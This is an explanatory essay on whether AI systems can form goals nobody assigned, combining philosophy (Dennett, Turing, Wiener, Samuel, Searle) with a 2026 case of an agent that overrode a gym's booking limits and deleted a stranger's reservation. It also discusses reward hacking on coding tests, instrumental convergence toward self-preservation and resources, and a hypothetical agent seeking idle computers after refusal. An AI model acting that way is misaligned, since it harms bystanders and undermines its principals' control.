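# Whether Machines Can Form New Goals, and How Goals Move among People, Institutions and Machines

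## What a goal is, and what it takes for one to be new

A machine has a goal when it organises its behaviour to bring about some outcome and keeps doing so as circumstances change. People give machines goals by writing them into a program, training a system until it behaves as they want, or typing an instruction. On one view, every goal a machine pursues must come from a person who put it there. On another, goals can also form inside a machine, or pass into it from other machines, without anyone choosing them. The question became practical in 2026, when AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves did things that neither their users nor their makers had asked for.

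One of these cases concerned a Pilates class in Melbourne. Andrew Bird, who runs a small AI company, used OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out errands for a person, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. In April 2026 he asked it for a place in a class that often filled up, and it booked him in months further ahead than the gym's rules allowed. He was also fourth on the waiting list for another class and, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, he asked whether he could move up. The agent cancelled the reservation of the person at the head of the list, which it could do because the gym's software never checked who was cancelling whose booking. Bird moved up to third. He asked the agent to undo the cancellation, but it could not. All this rests on Bird's own account. SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks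 gym to secure pilates class spot*, which reprints the BBC's report, adds that he has since deleted his blog post about it and that he turned down an interview.

Bird gave the agent one assigned goal, getting a place in a class. An assigned goal is one that a person or organisation deliberately gives a system. Getting round the date limit and shortening the queue were instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it reach another goal. Bird also left some limits unstated. He did not tell the agent to leave other members' bookings alone, just as he would not have told a friend he sent to the reception desk. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government agency that advises Australians on computer security, cites the case as an example of the risk of specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with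 what the user meant. Speaking to the Turkish news agency Anadolu, Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, used the older comparison of a genie who grants exactly what someone asks for.

Even the assigned goal is somewhat unclear here. Bird had asked a question about the waiting list, and someone who asks "can I move up?" may only want to know whether it is possible. In its reply, the agent described the cancellation as a test of whether the system would allow it. The agent therefore had to interpret the question before it had a goal, and part of what went wrong may have been that interpretation.

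### Goals, habits, means and ends

A system can do something reliably without having it as a goal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes the standard test for this difference in animals. Experimenters let a rat learn where the water is in a maze, and then move the water. If the rat soon stops running to the old spot, they conclude that it was running there for the water. If it keeps going, they conclude that it was acting from habit. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, draws the same distinction by what the system computes. Under goal-directed control, a system represents how valuable various outcomes are and, separately, which actions lead to them, and uses both to decide what to do. Under habitual control, it has learned only that certain actions are good in certain situations, and doesn't represent what they are good for.

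A final goal, which some writers call "terminal", is one that a system pursues for its own sake. What counts as final depends partly on one's starting assumptions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of a hedonist, for whom the final goal may be happiness, and a philosopher of duty, for whom it may be acting in accordance with a moral law. Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether a goal is final. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an AI assistant watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may much prefer ice cream and be looking after her health. To find out, the assistant would have to see what she chooses when vegetables stop being good for her. The Pilates case is clearer. Nothing in Bird's account suggests that the agent would have cancelled anyone's booking if the class had had room,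 which is a good reason to call the cancellation a means.

### How a language model learns, and what makes it an agent

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, the model predicts the next token at each point in an enormous collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. That probability is the training objective, the quantity that a training process adjusts the system to increase. Developers then usually train the model further on sample conversations, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing the page. Nobody writes a goal into the weights at any point. However, *Can AI systems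 have free will?* (2026) argues that a system that does nothing except reduce its prediction error could, as a by-product, end up with internal states that play the role of beliefs.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts instead of on text that people have already written. The model tries a task many times, a person or a program gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes the behaviour that led to high rewards more likely. Training usually counts the total reward over a whole attempt, so the system learns to take steps that bring no immediate reward but lead to reward later. Dung, following the philosopher Patrick Butlin, takes this as a basic sensitivity to instrumental value. But the reward only changes the model's weights, without explaining why it was given. If developers reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests, a model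 that aims to write correct code will get the reward, and so will a model that aims to pass the tests by any means. As long as writing correct code is the only way to pass, the training process cannot distinguish them. A system's learned goal is the goal it actually pursues after training, which may or may not match the training objective.

By itself a language model only produces text, and only when somebody prompts it. Ordinary software turns it into an agent, which here means an AI system that takes many steps by itself, using tools, to complete a task. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) lists the components as a language model, access to tools such as web search, and a set of instructions. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. This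 continues until the task is done or something stops it, and the user doesn't have to be present. A system can be an agent in this sense whether or not it has goals of its own. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Tuquero that such an agent was in essence no different from a chess program that beats him: "it's just a program pursuing its objectives."

### Three senses of "new"

Someone who says that a machine formed a new goal may mean only that the goal surprised the machine's designers. Bird's agent set about removing a stranger from a waiting list, which neither Bird nor Anthropic had asked for or, presumably, imagined. The removal was an unassigned goal, but it served the goal Bird did assign and would have had no point without it. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes dozens of the year's incidents as cases in which people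 defined the objective and the agents improvised the means.

A goal can also be new relative to training, when the goal a system learns differs from the training objective. This difference can exist before anyone uses the system. If the system pursues something other than the reward it was trained on but remains just as capable, researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) lists it among the standard explanations of how instrumental goals arise. Such a mismatch need not be bad. Developers who want an honest assistant may have no better reward to offer than the approval of human raters. If the model learns to aim for honesty, its goal differs from the training objective but is the one the developers meant to assign.

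The most demanding sense requires a new final goal, one that replaces a system's existing goals or is added to them. Bird's agent in Melbourne did not go on cancelling strangers' bookings after he had his place in the class. If it had, even when he asked it to stop and when the cancellations helped with none of his other tasks, one would have started to suspect that it had come to pursue short waiting lists for their own sake.

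Much of the dispute over whether machines can form goals arises because people mean different things by the phrase. Dung counts a system as highly autonomous only if it can develop novel goals that its designer did not intentionally give it, and he thinks cats meet this condition because they gain new preferences over their lives. He uses "goal" in a minimal sense, in which a system has a goal if saying so helps to predict, understand or control it. In *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* (2017), the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, asked about machines that choose their own goals, said that the main thing people do that "can't meaningfully be automated" is deciding what they ultimately want. A machine could meet Dung's condition without contradicting Wolfram's claim. Someone who denies that machines can originate final goals can accept examples of unforeseen instrumental ones, however alarming. Proving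 that every instrumental goal traces back to some instruction would also not reassure someone who worries about what training had already put into the model.

People also confuse the questions of what caused a goal, whose goal it is, and who is responsible for it. Several things caused the cancellation in Melbourne, among them Bird's request, the training Anthropic gave its model, the design of OpenClaw and the missing check in the gym's software. Whose goal it was is less clear. Bird says he had no intention of taking anyone's spot, so it was hardly his. The outside causes don't by themselves rule out that the goal was the agent's. A woman who became a doctor because her parents pushed her towards medicine may still have medicine as her own goal. Philosophers dispute whether a machine's purposes can ever be original in this way, or only derived from people's. On responsibility, IBTimes UK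 notes that the three Australian offences covering this sort of conduct all require proof that a person knew the access or the change was unauthorised. Bird learned of the cancellation when the agent told him, so a prosecutor could trace every cause and still have nobody to charge.

### The thermostat

All of this assumes that machines have goals. The usual test case in the philosophy of mind is the thermostat, which keeps a room at a set temperature, though most people are reluctant to say it wants anything.

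In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) described three ways to predict what a thing will do. One can use its physics, or its design, as people do when they look at the setting of an alarm clock to know when it will ring. The third way, which he called the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes. For Dennett, really having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in many cases.

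Dennett answers the obvious objection that this account gives everything goals. A lectern behaves just as it would if it wanted above all to stay where it is, but he excludes it because we learn nothing new about it by adopting the stance. He also denies that goals exist only in the observer's mind. Anyone can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works is a matter of fact. Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone would still miss a real pattern in the world if they didn't see that countless different movements would have served equally well to order the same 500 shares.

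Dennett does include the thermostat, at the very bottom of the scale. Its "beliefs" are hardly about temperature, since the same control unit, wired to other parts, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If it could also see people shivering and had to buy its own fuel, it would be harder to put to any other use. With enough additions like these, it makes sense to say that its states are about heat and about this room. Dennett finds "no magic moment" between the simple device and the elaborate one.

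Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thought this too generous. He proposed a unity condition, under which talk of goals is legitimate only where it ties together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. An animal that stalks, digs and waits by a burrow in response to different sights and smells meets the condition, because these actions share no physical description but each tends to bring it food. A sea creature that waves its tentacles whenever it meets a certain chemical fails, as does the thermostat, because stimulus and response fully describe what happens. Bird's agent does better than these, because booking past a date limit and deleting a stranger's reservation are different operations, and the simplest description of both is that they served to get Bird into a class.

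Other philosophers, including Jerry Fodor and Ned Block, held that a system has a goal only if it contains an internal representation of that goal, however well we can predict its behaviour by assuming it has the goal. Dennett thought some version of this would probably prove true of human brains, but did not think it had to be. For him, an inner state is a representation because of the part it plays in regulating behaviour. The thermostat is a problem for Fodor and Block's requirement too, because the position of its dial arguably stands for twenty degrees and certainly helps to control the boiler. Anyone who wants to deny that thermostats have goals has to say what more an inner state must do.

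In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) made the demand specific enough to test. They count an inner state as a goal if it forms before the action, allows different means in different surroundings, and lasts while the action is under way. They gave an open language model multi-step programming tasks and found 122 attention heads (components that carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones) whose output encoded the next step. Three tokens before the model began to write the code for a step, a probe on those heads could describe the step correctly about nine times in ten. When they copied the encoding into a program in another language, it triggered the same operation in up to 96% of trials. The goal lasted only in a sense, because the model seems to keep working it out again, by rereading its instructions and comparing them with what it has written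 so far, rather than storing it. Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that this does not qualify as having a goal if that means keeping one representation in place from start to finish, though it does on Fodor's account, which requires only that the content be explicitly represented whenever it causes behaviour. Every step in those tasks came from the prompt, so the experiment bears on whether a model can have a goal but leaves open where an unassigned one might come from.

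The two approaches also disagree about what a new goal would look like. For Dennett, a system has acquired one when the old description of what it wants stops predicting its behaviour and a different description starts to. Someone who demands an inner state would want to find a representation that was not there before and show that it drives what the system does. Neither is easy to establish for a language model, even setting aside the argument in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from behaviour or internal states. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that we can assume an animal wants food, safety and a mate, and infer from its actions what it believes. With a language model, both the wants and the beliefs are uncertain, and many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.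 Bird's agent may have been trying to get Bird a place in the class, or only to complete whatever task it had, and it would have done the same thing that day in April either way.

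## Philosophical arguments over whether a machine can originate a goal

The oldest argument on this subject grew out of a remark about calculation. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published an English translation of an article on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished, and added long notes. In one note she warned against exaggerating the engine's powers, writing that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. She was writing about mathematical results, but her remark extends easily to goals. On this argument, a machine does only what its instructions determine, and people write the instructions, so anything the machine produces, including a goal, came from people.

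In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asked what "originate" means. If it means doing something really new, people may fail too, since nobody can be certain that his own original work did not grow out of what he was taught. If it means surprising people, machines already do this, and they often surprised Turing himself. He thought people overlooked this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. But a programmer can know every instruction in a program and still have to run it to find out what it does.

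Turing also proposed a machine whose behaviour nobody would write out in advance. Programmers would start with something simple, like a child's mind, and teach it with rewards and punishments, much as reinforcement learning does now. He expected the teacher to know little about what was happening inside the pupil. He compared an ordinary machine to an atomic pile below the critical size, in which a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a larger pile the disturbance keeps growing, and he wondered whether an idea could do the same in a machine, though he said this was not a convincing argument.

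Turing's reply is a good answer about results but a weaker one about goals. His machine pupil would find its own ways to earn rewards, but the teacher would still decide what to reward. Turing did not ask whether the pupil might come to want something else.

### The purpose put into the machine

Ten years later, two people who knew the learning machines of the day argued directly about machines' purposes in the journal *Science*. One was Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He thought the belief made people complacent, because they inferred from it that they could always step in and change the machine's course.

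His own argument starts from the fact that a learning machine changes its policy with experience, so its designer loses track of many of the steps by which it reaches its conclusions. It also works much faster than people, who may not understand what it is doing in time to correct it. They should therefore make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may go bankrupt making unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. If the rules for victory in a war game did not match what the country wanted, a machine that learned strategy from the game might win on points even though the country was lost.

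In both examples a person chose the purpose and the machine pursued it. Wiener went further only in a passage on slavery. Masters want a slave to be intelligent and obedient, but he thought complete intelligence and complete subservience were incompatible. He supposed that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a duller Roman owner. He feared the same of machines as they improved, but he did not explain how a machine would acquire aims different from its owner's.

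Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, had written the checkers program that served as Wiener's main example, and he replied that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his refutation, which is that a machine has no will and, apart from the odd malfunction, nothing comes out of it "which has not been put in". The intentions it seems to have are therefore the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. Samuel added that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. He never accepted Wiener's view. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and two decades later he still wrote of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation"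 in a letter that accompanies his comments on *The Future of Automatic Machinery*.

Samuel's own program is a good test of his claim. As Wiener describes such machines, the simplest kind scores each legal move on factors such as pieces gained or lost and how freely the pieces can move. Each factor has a numerical weight, and the machine plays the move with the highest score. A learning machine also stops from time to time to review past games. It looks for the weights that best separate wins from losses, then uses them in later play. After 10 to 20 hours, the checkers machines could beat the person who had programmed them.

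Samuel put in the rules of checkers and a procedure that found those weights. He did not put in the weights themselves, at least not in the same way, because he did not know them. If "put in" covers everything that follows from a program and the games it has played, Samuel's claim is true, but it is hard to see what it rules out, since a person's character presumably follows from her genes and everything that has happened to her. The claim is false of the weights if "put in" covers only what the programmer had in mind.

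On final goals, though, Samuel has the stronger argument. The program changed how much importance it gave to mobility, which is a means of winning, but it always played to win. In 1959 he had written that he gave it "a sense of direction" along with the rules, and learning did not change that direction. The same is true of later game-playing systems. Joyce Chai, a computer scientist, and Peter Railton, a philosopher, regard the idea that systems yield only what people build into them as increasingly out of date. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), they cite AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and, according to its developers, improved as they took human input away. AlphaZero made moves that no one had taught it, but it did not decide what counted as winning.

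The weak point in Samuel's argument is his assumption that programmers specify their intentions in advance. This is nearly true of his checkers program, because it measured what he wanted. The developers of a language model specify a training objective, but the model runs without it after training. If the model has learned a different goal, the developers did not intend that goal, and no rule they specified derives it from what they did intend. Samuel made an exception for malfunctions, but a model that competently and reliably pursues the wrong goal has not malfunctioned in any ordinary sense.

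### Original and derived purpose

Samuel thought it absurd that people might be as mechanical as machines, but Dennett thought this was roughly true. In the 1980s, Dennett used it to argue against the idea that a machine's purposes must be second-hand.

The philosophers Daniel Dennett was attacking distinguish between derived purposes, which a thing has only because somebody made it or uses it for something, and original purposes, which a thing has in its own right. (They usually write about "intentionality", the property of being about something, but they draw the same line for goals.) An encyclopedia is about thousands of things, but only because people designed it for their own use. A computer that answers questions from the encyclopedia is still a tool. A chess computer tries to beat its opponent, but again only because its makers wanted it to. John Searle, the best-known defender of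 this position, concluded that people have original intentionality but no artefact does, and Jerry Fodor agreed with him about artefacts. Dennett remarked that these examples are persuasive but not really an argument. To turn them into one, we have to add the premise that if a thing has an aim only because it serves the interests of whoever built it, the aim is not really its own.

Dennett began with an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. When a disc of the right weight, size and metal drops through the slot, the machine enters a certain state and delivers a drink. We call it a mistake when a worthless slug triggers that state, but the mechanism responds to slugs and quarters in the same way. The machine is a quarter detector only because its owners want quarters. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa from the same stock as the US quarter, so the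 machine would also work in Panama, where the same state would signal a quarter-balboa. An American quarter would then count as a slug, although no part of the machine had changed. Dennett held that the machine identified its first Panamanian coin correctly if the local Pepsi franchise had chosen it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, but that its first acceptance meant nothing if it had arrived in Panama by mistake.

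Searle and Fodor could accept all of this as a description of how derived purposes work. Dennett's next example is harder for them. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate until 2401. A fixed shelter couldn't move if someone decided to build a freeway through it, so you build a giant robot to carry you around and keep you safe. It must find energy, avoid danger and compete or cooperate with other people's robots. Since you will be unconscious, you have to design it to make its own plans. It will derive new goals from its ultimate goal of preserving you, and some of these may occupy it for a century and do you no good. Another robot might even persuade it to put a different mission ahead of its own. It would also need to monitor itself closely enough to report what it was doing and why. Still, if Searle is right, the robot never really plans or decides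 anything, because it has only the purposes you gave it.

Dennett then pointed out that the biologist Richard Dawkins had already told this story about us, describing organisms as survival machines that natural selection shaped to carry their genes into the future. We are related to our genes as the robot is to its sleeping owner. So if a purpose is derived whenever the thing that has it exists to serve something else's interests, human purposes are derived. But human purposes are as real as any, so a derived purpose can be real, and Searle needs some other reason to deny that the robot has real purposes. Dennett accepted that nobody's purposes are original. People can still ignore the goal of preserving their genes and choose a highest good of their own, and he saw no reason in principle why the robot could not do the same.

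An obvious reply is that genes want nothing, so nothing can get a purpose from them. The drinks machine gets its purpose from its owner, who does want quarters. Dennett admitted that this was awkward, but he answered that natural selection favoured hearts because they pump blood, whatever sound they make, and so it produces things with a purpose that nobody had in mind. His later paper, *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, takes its title from a Victorian critic of Darwin. The critic was appalled by the idea that one could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it, but Dennett thought the idea was exactly right.

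Dennett held that where two interpretations of behaviour fit equally well, there is no further fact about which is correct, for frogs or for people. A frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. This is a mistake if the frog is trying to catch flies, but not if it is after any small dark thing that moves. In a pond, small dark moving things are nearly always flies, so selection favoured both goals equally. On his view, the same is true of a coding model if nothing in its training or behaviour separates writing correct code from passing tests. Many philosophers find this incredible in their own case. Saul Kripke gave the classic expression of their feeling when he wrote that surely he knew, directly, what he meant by "plus". Dennett thought that confidence was hard to reconcile with being a product of evolution.

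Fred Dretske agreed with Searle about the computers of the time, but he thought learning might give a machine original purposes. He told Dennett that we could build an artefact that acquired such purposes, but not one that had them from the moment of its creation. At first its states would have only the functions its engineers assigned, but they could come to have functions of their own once it had learned from its dealings with the world. Fodor objected that this requires a line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when the meaning is fixed, and nothing marks where the first period ends. Dennett added that if learning can produce original purposes within one lifetime, natural selection can do so over many. Dretske's proposal makes it difficult to deny that a language model has original purposes simply because people built it, since everything it can do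 comes from training. His followers would have to argue about whether learning from lessons that developers chose is the right kind of learning.

Searle also argued that since nobody expects a computer simulation of a storm to leave us wet, we shouldn't expect a simulation of mental processes to have mental processes. In *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig observe that a simulated chess game is a chess game and simulated addition is addition, so the argument depends on whether minds are more like storms or more like addition. They also note that nineteenth-century chemists accepted synthetic urea as urea because it had the right properties, but a wine chemically identical to Château Latour would not be Château Latour unless it came from the right place. If having a goal depends only on a thing's properties, as being urea does, it doesn't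 matter who made the machine. Although Searle emphasizes what brains can do, he needs purposes to depend at least partly on their origin, as the wine's identity does, and Dennett uses his robot to make us doubt that they do.

### Artefacts, human projects and living things

In *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, Willem Fourie draws on Aristotle to deny that machines can originate goals. Aristotle held that a natural thing contains the source of its own characteristic changes, so an acorn grows into an oak because of what it is. An artefact such as a bed has no such source. It burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed, and it will not become a bed again unless someone rebuilds it. AI systems are also artefacts, though very complicated ones, and Fourie concludes that people impose goals on them through design, training and deployment.

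Fourie accepts that AI systems can have goals nobody assigned. Some of these follow by what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity, which means that an end can come about only if certain other things are in place. For example, a system whose task takes months has to keep running for months, whatever the task is. Other goals arise by accident, when training, users' requests and the surrounding infrastructure combine in a way nobody intended. Fourie also notes that people may impose different ends on different layers of an AI system, from the hardware up to the finished service, and that these ends can conflict.

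The bed example makes the argument look easier than it is, because we can attribute whatever a bed does to either the wood or the carpenter. Suppose that developers train a model to be honest and it learns to seek approval instead. Neither the nature of silicon nor anyone's design explains that goal. Fourie's scheme would probably classify it as accidental. But the model might pursue it as steadily as a goal that people gave it on purpose, in which case "accidental" would describe how the goal arose without settling whose it is.

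Elena Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, accepts that AI systems can identify and pursue goals, and that they might even set some. But people design these systems to serve a research programme or some other human interest, so any goals the systems set to overcome particular obstacles would be sub-goals of human ones. Her example is an app that monitors people's mental health and, when the signs are ambiguous, overestimates the risk that a user will harm himself. The overestimate can't be explained from the software alone, without knowing that the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. She argues the same about artificial life. If scientists made organisms that could reproduce, the offspring would exist because breeding them was cheaper than building each generation from scratch, whereas an animal has survival and reproduction as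 goals whether or not anyone has a use for it.

Popa is right about why such systems exist, but their goals can still differ from their designers' goals. If everyone who rang a helpline while her app was in training needed to, the app might learn only to get people to ring. Once released, it would send healthy users to the phone and tie up the line for the rest. It would keep getting people to ring even when this no longer served their well-being, as it had in training. The app's goal would then not be a sub-goal of its designers' goals, even though we could trace the failure to them. Being able to trace it may be all Popa needs, since her main aim is to keep moral responsibility with people.

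Her contrast with animals points to a different argument, which the biologists Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) make in full in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* They argue that life is precarious because an organism has to find food, avoid being eaten, and keep making its own chemical components so that it doesn't fall apart. Some outcomes are therefore good or bad for the organism itself, not just for someone who uses it. Machines are not alive in this way, they argue, so any agency a machine appears to have really belongs to the people who made it. Soto and Sonnenschein conclude that machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency of their own. The biologist Johannes Jaeger has similarly argued that AI "agents" only mimic real agency.

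This does identify something that the thermostat lacks, since a thermostat loses nothing if the room gets cold. However, some biologists doubt that agency is a useful idea even for organisms. *Biological agency*, a critique in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, rejects the claim that organisms have a capacity for self-determined, goal-directed activity that physiology, development and natural selection cannot explain. It argues that feedback mechanisms, which evolved by natural selection and work at many scales, explain the same phenomena better. If this is right, organisms have no extra ingredient that machines must lack, although one might equally conclude that bacteria have no goals of their own either. The critique does not apply to a more modest version of the argument, in which being alive gives an organism a stake in what happens and ordinary mechanisms explain how.

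The modest version is harder to answer, but it concerns having a stake in an outcome, and a system may be able to pursue an outcome without having a stake in it. A chess program, for example, plays to win even though it has nothing to lose. A machine's existence might also be precarious. Dennett's robot has to find fuel and avoid destruction for four centuries, and the main thing it lacks is the ability to make its own parts. Anyone who thinks this keeps the robot from having goals needs to explain why making one's own parts matters so much.

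### Systems that revise their goals

Some writers think that AI agents have already made these arguments out of date. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) describes a shift from systems that optimise objectives set from outside to systems that represent, evaluate and revise their own goals, and calls the result "synthetic teleology". Such an agent plans, acts, evaluates the result and changes its plan. On this account, its purpose no longer comes only from its designer, because the agent maintains it by repeated self-evaluation. The paper adds that none of this implies consciousness.

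The paper is theoretical and offers no experiment to support this claim, and its key word, "goal", has a broad meaning. If I ask an agent to raise my shop's sales, it may give up on advertising and try cutting prices. This revises a goal, and it may surprise me, but the agent judges both plans by the sales figures, the standard I gave it. To revise the final goal, it would seem to need a further standard. Either someone gave it that standard, or it used an earlier one to arrive at it, and so on. A defender of Samuel would say that this chain has to end with a person.

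But the same regress applies to people. A woman who leaves the law to become a musician judges the change by values that have earlier sources. At a symposium in Montreal in May 2026, the philosopher Jeff Sebo warned against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, whom biology and upbringing also shape. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, records his remarks. The regress argument also assumes that a goal can change only when somebody has a reason to change it. But people's goals can shift through habit, age and company, without any decision, and training can change a network's weights regardless of its goals. Whether a system would ever have good reason to change its final goal is a separate question. Chai and Railton write that people still specify most AI systems' goals, but that nothing in the idea of agency requires this. They add that agents in nature modify their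 ends as well as their means, which helps them cope when circumstances change.

According to Facal, the participants in Montreal generally agreed that present AI systems pursue goals that people assign to them. They may have been right about most systems, but they could not have established this from a definition of agency, which can only specify what would count as a machine's own goal. If a goal is one's own only when it has no outside source, then machines have none, and neither do people if Dennett is right. If a goal has to belong to something that can starve, today's software has none, whatever it does. But many people who ask whether a machine has its own goals want to know whether it is pursuing something that nobody assigned and that serves no assigned goal. Samuel could be fairly sure that his checkers program was not, because he had written the part that set its goal. Nobody has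 written that part of a language model, so someone has to examine the model to find out.

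## Theories of how a goal nobody assigned could form in a machine

Planning is the most familiar process that could produce a goal nobody assigned. Suppose a company asks an agent to work through a batch of programming tasks on a shared computer. The agent predicts that it will solve more of them with extra computing time. This gives it a reason to seek more time, even though the company mentioned only the tasks. If an administrator refuses its request and the agent then looks for an idle machine, getting extra computing time has become an instrumental goal.

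Most instrumental goals are specific to a task, but a few help with almost any task. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro called these "basic drives", tendencies that an advanced AI system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom presented the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals because achieving them would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

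An agent whose goal lies some way in the future can usually do more for it by still existing then, so it has a reason to stay in operation even if it doesn't fear death or value survival for its own sake. As Stuart Russell puts it, a machine can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Bostrom added better reasoning, better technology and more resources to the list of things an agent could want because they help with its other goals. He disliked calling these "drives" because the word suggests an urge. Most adults fill in tax returns whatever their other goals, for example, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

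In his view, even a modest-looking goal could lead to unlimited acquisition. An agent that wants to make 32 paperclips can make them, count them, and recheck the count. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if checking has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it will keep checking and keep acquiring whatever it needs for that. This assumes the agent always prefers a slightly higher probability of success. An agent satisfied with 99% would soon stop.

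Whether an agent seeks knowledge or resources also depends on its circumstances. Bostrom noted that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own, and that one that arrives late among powerful competitors may find no resources worth the effort of getting them. Similarly, the larva of the sea squirt digests part of its brain after fixing itself permanently to a rock. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested that a machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the Earth's resources to build computers for the job. AI did help to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, without taking over the world's other computers. Minsky had identified a reason for such a machine to want more computers, but whether it acts on that reason depends on the effort and resources needed to get them and on what else it is trying to do.

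The argument applies to systems that compare plans by how well they would serve a goal. A system that merely repeats what worked before may also seek resources, but it would do so because seeking them worked in the past, not because they would be useful.

### Means that outlast their ends

When a planner derives a goal from a task, the goal should end when the task does. If the company cancels its batch of programming work, the agent has no further reason to want computing time. People, though, often keep wanting something they first wanted only as a means, even after the original purpose is gone. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport called this the functional autonomy of motives. For example, a man who went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea decades later, after becoming a rich banker.

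The computer scientist Pei Wang built the same possibility into an AI system called NARS, which he describes in *The self-organization of goals*. People give NARS its original goals, which are statements for it to make true, and it uses its beliefs to derive further goals from them. If it has the goal "the tasks are finished" and believes from experience that extra computing time tends to lead to finished tasks, it can derive the goal "extra computing time is available". Before acting on this goal, NARS adjusts the statement's desire-value, a number that reflects all the goals it has considered so far. It pursues only statements with a high desire-value, and when two goals call for opposite actions, it pursues the one with the higher value.

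From then on, NARS handles the derived goal independently, whereas a subroutine in an ordinary program always ends before the routine that called it. NARS doesn't permanently record which goal came from which, so its goal of getting computing time can persist after the company cancels the tasks. Wang designed it this way because NARS never has as much time, memory or knowledge as it could use, and tracing every goal back to its source would be very inefficient. The derived goal may also still be worth pursuing, because other goals have come to depend on it or because the old task may return.

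A derived goal can work against the goal it came from, since the belief connecting them may be wrong. For example, an agent that reserves the whole shared computer might leave no room for the tests its programs have to pass. Wang calls this "goal alienation". He concludes that nobody can control an AI system just by giving it good original goals, such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because what it later pursues also depends on its experience. He doesn't think this is all bad. Music and games were usually means to something else at first, he says, and now people enjoy them for their own sake.

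Wang thinks goal alienation is inevitable in any truly intelligent system. He considers a system that adopts a goal only after proving it consistent with the original ones, but he thinks it would be no more intelligent than a conventional computer. A less demanding alternative is a system that occasionally checks whether its older goals still serve any purpose and drops the ones that don't. It would miss some, but the amount of alienation would depend on how often and how carefully it checked.

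This account also treats goals as separate items, each with its own strength, but a language model may not store them that way. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that their model seemed to work out its next step each time by rereading its instructions. If so, deleting the instructions should also remove the step. But an agent may also keep written notes, and a note to get more computing time can remain after somebody withdraws the task that prompted it.

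### Goals that earn the same reward

Planning and functional autonomy both start from a goal that somebody assigned. Training can go wrong earlier, by producing a system whose goal was never the intended one. The classic account of this is *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Training searches for model weights that score well on the training objective. It might find a model that itself searches, looking for plans that score well on an objective represented inside the model. Hubinger and colleagues called this learned optimisation. The developers chose the training objective, but nobody chose the one inside the model, and rewards affect it only through the model's behaviour.

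Rewards can't separate two internal objectives if the same plan is best for both in every training case, as with the coding model that may aim either for correct code or for passing the tests. More training of the same kind won't separate them either. The developers need a case in which the best plans differ, and they may not think of one if the unintended objective has never occurred to them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right.

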